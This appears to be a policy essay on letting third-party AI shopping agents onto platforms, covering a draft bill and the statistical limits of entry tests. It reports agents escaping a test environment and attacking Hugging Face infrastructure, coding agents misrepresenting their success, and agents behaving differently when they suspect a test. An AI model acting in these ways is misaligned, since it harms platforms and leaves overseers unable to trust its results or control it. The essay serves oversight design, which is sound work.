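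A platform could refuse an agent if its operator hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the user has withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that fails the platform's security and privacy standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC for publication. The platform would have to give the operator an explanation and time to fix the problem, provisionally set at 14 days in the draft. It could keep the agent out during that time. The operator could then appeal to the FTC, which could overrule a refusal that is arbitrary or unsupported. A platform that connects its own agent to the store would have to offer rivals an equivalent connection.

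This is a sensible compromise between the two arguments, because a platform could still act at once against a dangerous agent but would have to defend the decision afterwards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways in. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack. Registration wouldn't have stopped them, since they never asked for admission, but the attack shows how much damage a platform has to plan for.

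The firm also points out that the bill assumes agents will use a separate entrance, and doesn't deal with an agent that controls its user's own browser. An operator that found the duties too strict could keep using the browser, which has carried less legal risk since the August ruling. The separate entrance will also take time to build. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the technical prerequisites for it aren't in place, and the draft bill gives the federal standards agency 180 days to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and permission.

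The duties in the draft protect the agent's own user, but not other customers or sellers. A platform could charge for very frequent requests in proportion to the cost and risk to itself, which might keep its servers from overloading but wouldn't compensate shoppers who found items sold out. If a marketplace ran a trial with and without an agent and found that the agent left other buyers worse off, the draft would give it no clear ground for refusal. Adding such a ground would be risky while platforms run the trials themselves, because a forecast of harm to the group is harder to check than a missing signature, and a platform could use it to keep out a rival.

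## How far a passed test predicts behaviour after entry

Suppose a platform gives a rival's shopping agent a fair trial and it completes 50 purchases without a mistake. The platform still knows less about the agent than it might think. If the agent fails with probability p on each purchase, and one purchase doesn't affect the next, the chance of n purchases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as plausible unless it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore solves

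(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an agent that passes n trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 6% after 50 trials, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

Some failures of real agents are rare enough for a short trial to miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. An agent that did this in 2% of trials would have a 36% chance of completing 50 independent trials without doing it once. A tester would need about 150 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

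Fatal car crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great many miles of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to complete 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

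Less serious harm is easier to test for. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be a long enough test. California requires 50,000 test miles, which is too few even for ordinary crashes. Cars that drove that far without a crash could still have a true rate of 60 crashes per million miles, about thirty times the reported rate for human drivers.

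Waymo collected evidence on this scale only after regulators had let it in. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes the company's analysis of 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. The fleet adds 50 million miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it passed 275 million that summer. RAND's standard also requires that nobody dies over that distance. The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

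### A thousand copies of one model

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model may fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents trade in a market that suffers a shock once a month. Each agent has a 1% chance of responding by selling everything, and the market can absorb up to 50 such sellers.

| Agents in the market | Average number that sell | Chance that more than 50 sell |
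|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated agents | 10 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 copies that always react alike | 10 | 1% |

The average is the same for the copies and the unrelated agents, but the copies either all hold or all sell. They would crash the market about once every eight years, while the unrelated agents would almost never do so.

Copies can mislead a tester in the same way. If a gatekeeper puts 1,000 copies through one simulated shock and none of them sells, the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 0.3%. If the copies always react alike, though, the gatekeeper has run only one trial. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they meet different customers and their choices vary a little at random. If r is the correlation between any two copies' failures, then n copies tell the tester about as much about the average failure rate as

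n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent trials. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. The gatekeeper would learn much more by running ten copies through a hundred different shocks.

### Right once and right every time

A model can answer a question correctly and later get it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Those five averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on all four tries. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions.

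A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In a market full of copies of one model, every copy would fail on the first kind of question, while failures on the second kind would be more scattered. Using models from several companies would help only partly, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial puzzle.

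Varying the questions matters as much as repeating them. Among the 12 best models, when a group of four question variants caused any failures, they usually came from only one variant. A gatekeeper that chose one variant at random would miss such a weakness three times out of four, however often it repeated the question.

Single tries also make candidates look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. Results also depend on how much a model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 67.6% of groups at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at its low one. An operator could pass a test at the highest setting and then run the agent at the low one to save money, so a licence should specify the setting.

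These were single questions without tools, so the scores are not failure rates for agents. An agent can sometimes correct its own mistakes, but it also has more chances to make them. If it gets each step of a 30-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 74% of the time.

### Agents that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, according to reports from late 2026 by Anthropic (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*) and Britain's AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, a good result in an entry trial is weaker evidence of how it will behave once admitted. Tests can also understate how safely an agent will behave. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps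 in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

Car regulators have faced this problem before. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same misleading result. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI agent might behave differently in tests without its operator intending or even noticing it.

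### What changes once the agent is inside

A test result applies to the version tested. Suppose a marketplace wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1% and can run 50 realistic trials a day. It needs 3,000 trials without a failure, which take 60 days. If the developer updates the model every two months, it replaces each version just as the marketplace finishes testing it. The marketplace could carry over some of the old evidence after a minor update, but small changes can add up to an agent that nobody has tested, a risk ESMA warns about with trading algorithms.

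The group can change even if the agent doesn't. In the invented example of agents sharing a resource, adding a fifth agent raises the total, but adding an identical sixth lowers it. It can be hard to tell whether a real fleet has passed that point, as driverless cars show. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although its crash rate per mile fell. Whether the city's total number of crashes rose depends on what the passengers would have done otherwise.

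TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives figures from an independent study, which put Waymo at 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers at 4.06. If a share s of Waymo's miles replaces human driving, each million miles changes the number of crashes by

1.28 − 4.06s

The fleet reduces crashes as long as s is above about 32%. If fares fell and the cars began to attract mostly people who would otherwise have walked or taken a train, s could drop below that level, and the fleet would then add crashes even if its driving got no worse. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the replaced drivers are average and leaves out crashes that the cars cause but aren't involved in.

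People also adapt to an agent. Drivers who learn that driverless cars always give way may start cutting in front of them. Employees who supervise an agent may check it carefully during a trial and less carefully after months of good work. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2% of cases, and its supervisors catch 90% of the mistakes during the trial but only half a year later. The share of cases with an uncaught mistake rises from 0.2% to 1%, although the agent has not changed. Even if an update halved the agent's error rate, more mistakes would get through than during the trial. Adaptation can also help, as it did for the video game players who gradually got used to an automated teammate.

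### Where more testing stops helping

More testing works best for fairly common failures that the tester can reproduce. A few hundred varied trials would expose most of an agent's frequent mistakes, and repeating each trial would show how consistently the agent behaves. For rarer failures, a gatekeeper can collect the remaining evidence through staged deployment, using the rule of three to set the size of each stage.

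Suppose an agent has completed n trials without failure, and the marketplace can tolerate an average of T failures in the next stage. At the highest plausible failure rate, 3/n, the agent can make

T × n/3

deals before it is expected to reach that number. After 300 clean trials, a marketplace that can tolerate ten failed deals could allow 1,000. If those also went well, the agent would have 1,300 clean deals behind it and could make about 4,300 more. The stages grow quickly because a failed deal does limited damage.

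The same formula allows much slower growth when the failure would be a disaster. If the marketplace accepts at most a one-in-ten chance of a crash in the next stage, T is about 0.1, and 300 clean trials justify only ten more deals. That pace is impractical, so the marketplace has to limit the damage from each mistake, such as by capping what an agent can spend. It also needs a separate limit on how many agents use the same model, because the formula predicts the average number of failures, not whether they happen at once. Waymo's precautionary checks, for example, had worked in small power cuts before many of its cars stalled together in San Francisco.

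Repeating a test doesn't help if the agent recognises it, and no test before entry can cover a version or a membership that doesn't exist yet. For these problems the gatekeeper needs evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and audits in which testers look for bad behaviour, because each method has weaknesses. Monitoring can find a moderately common fault quickly. An agent that cheats in 2% of its deals and makes 1,000 deals a day will cheat about 20 times on the first day. Somebody still has to notice, though, and the platform in *BazaarBench* recorded many such deals as completed. The AI Security Institute warns that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so a gatekeeper shouldn't loosen its entry test on the assumption that monitoring will catch everything.

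Once monitoring finds a problem, the gatekeeper must be able to revoke permission quickly. If 1,000 copies of an agent each make ten deals an hour, a committee that takes a day to decide lets through 240,000 more deals. Suspending the agents at once, as *Delegation Rights* proposes for severe dangers, would avoid that delay. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that some uncertainty about cars would remain whatever the tests showed, and that regulators should write rules designed to change as evidence came in.

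### What an imperfect gate still does

An entry test that can't prove an agent safe can still keep out bad ones. The table shows how often agents with different failure rates would pass a test of 50 independent trials with no failures allowed.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

A careless operator whose agent fails one time in ten will almost certainly be refused, so they have a good reason to fix the agent before applying. That reason is weaker if reapplying is free. An agent that fails 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A gatekeeper could prevent this by charging for each attempt, requiring more clean trials after a failure, or combining the results of all attempts, provided an identity check links the attempts to one operator.

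An admission test also makes it easier to establish who is liable for harm. To apply, an operator has to identify itself, state what the agent will do and submit a particular version. If the agent later causes harm while running a different version or doing an undeclared task, the injured party can show that the operator broke a condition of entry, which is usually easier than proving that the software was carelessly designed. Cruise was criminally fined for a false report about a collision, and prosecutors didn't have to show that its driving software was unreasonably dangerous.

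This benefit depends on how the law treats a pass. Warner's draft bill would give certified operators the benefit of the doubt, which would reward them for having their agents tested but could also protect an operator whose agent passed by luck. A court could treat a pass as evidence that the operator took care before entry and still hold the operator responsible for ignoring complaints or changing the agent afterwards.
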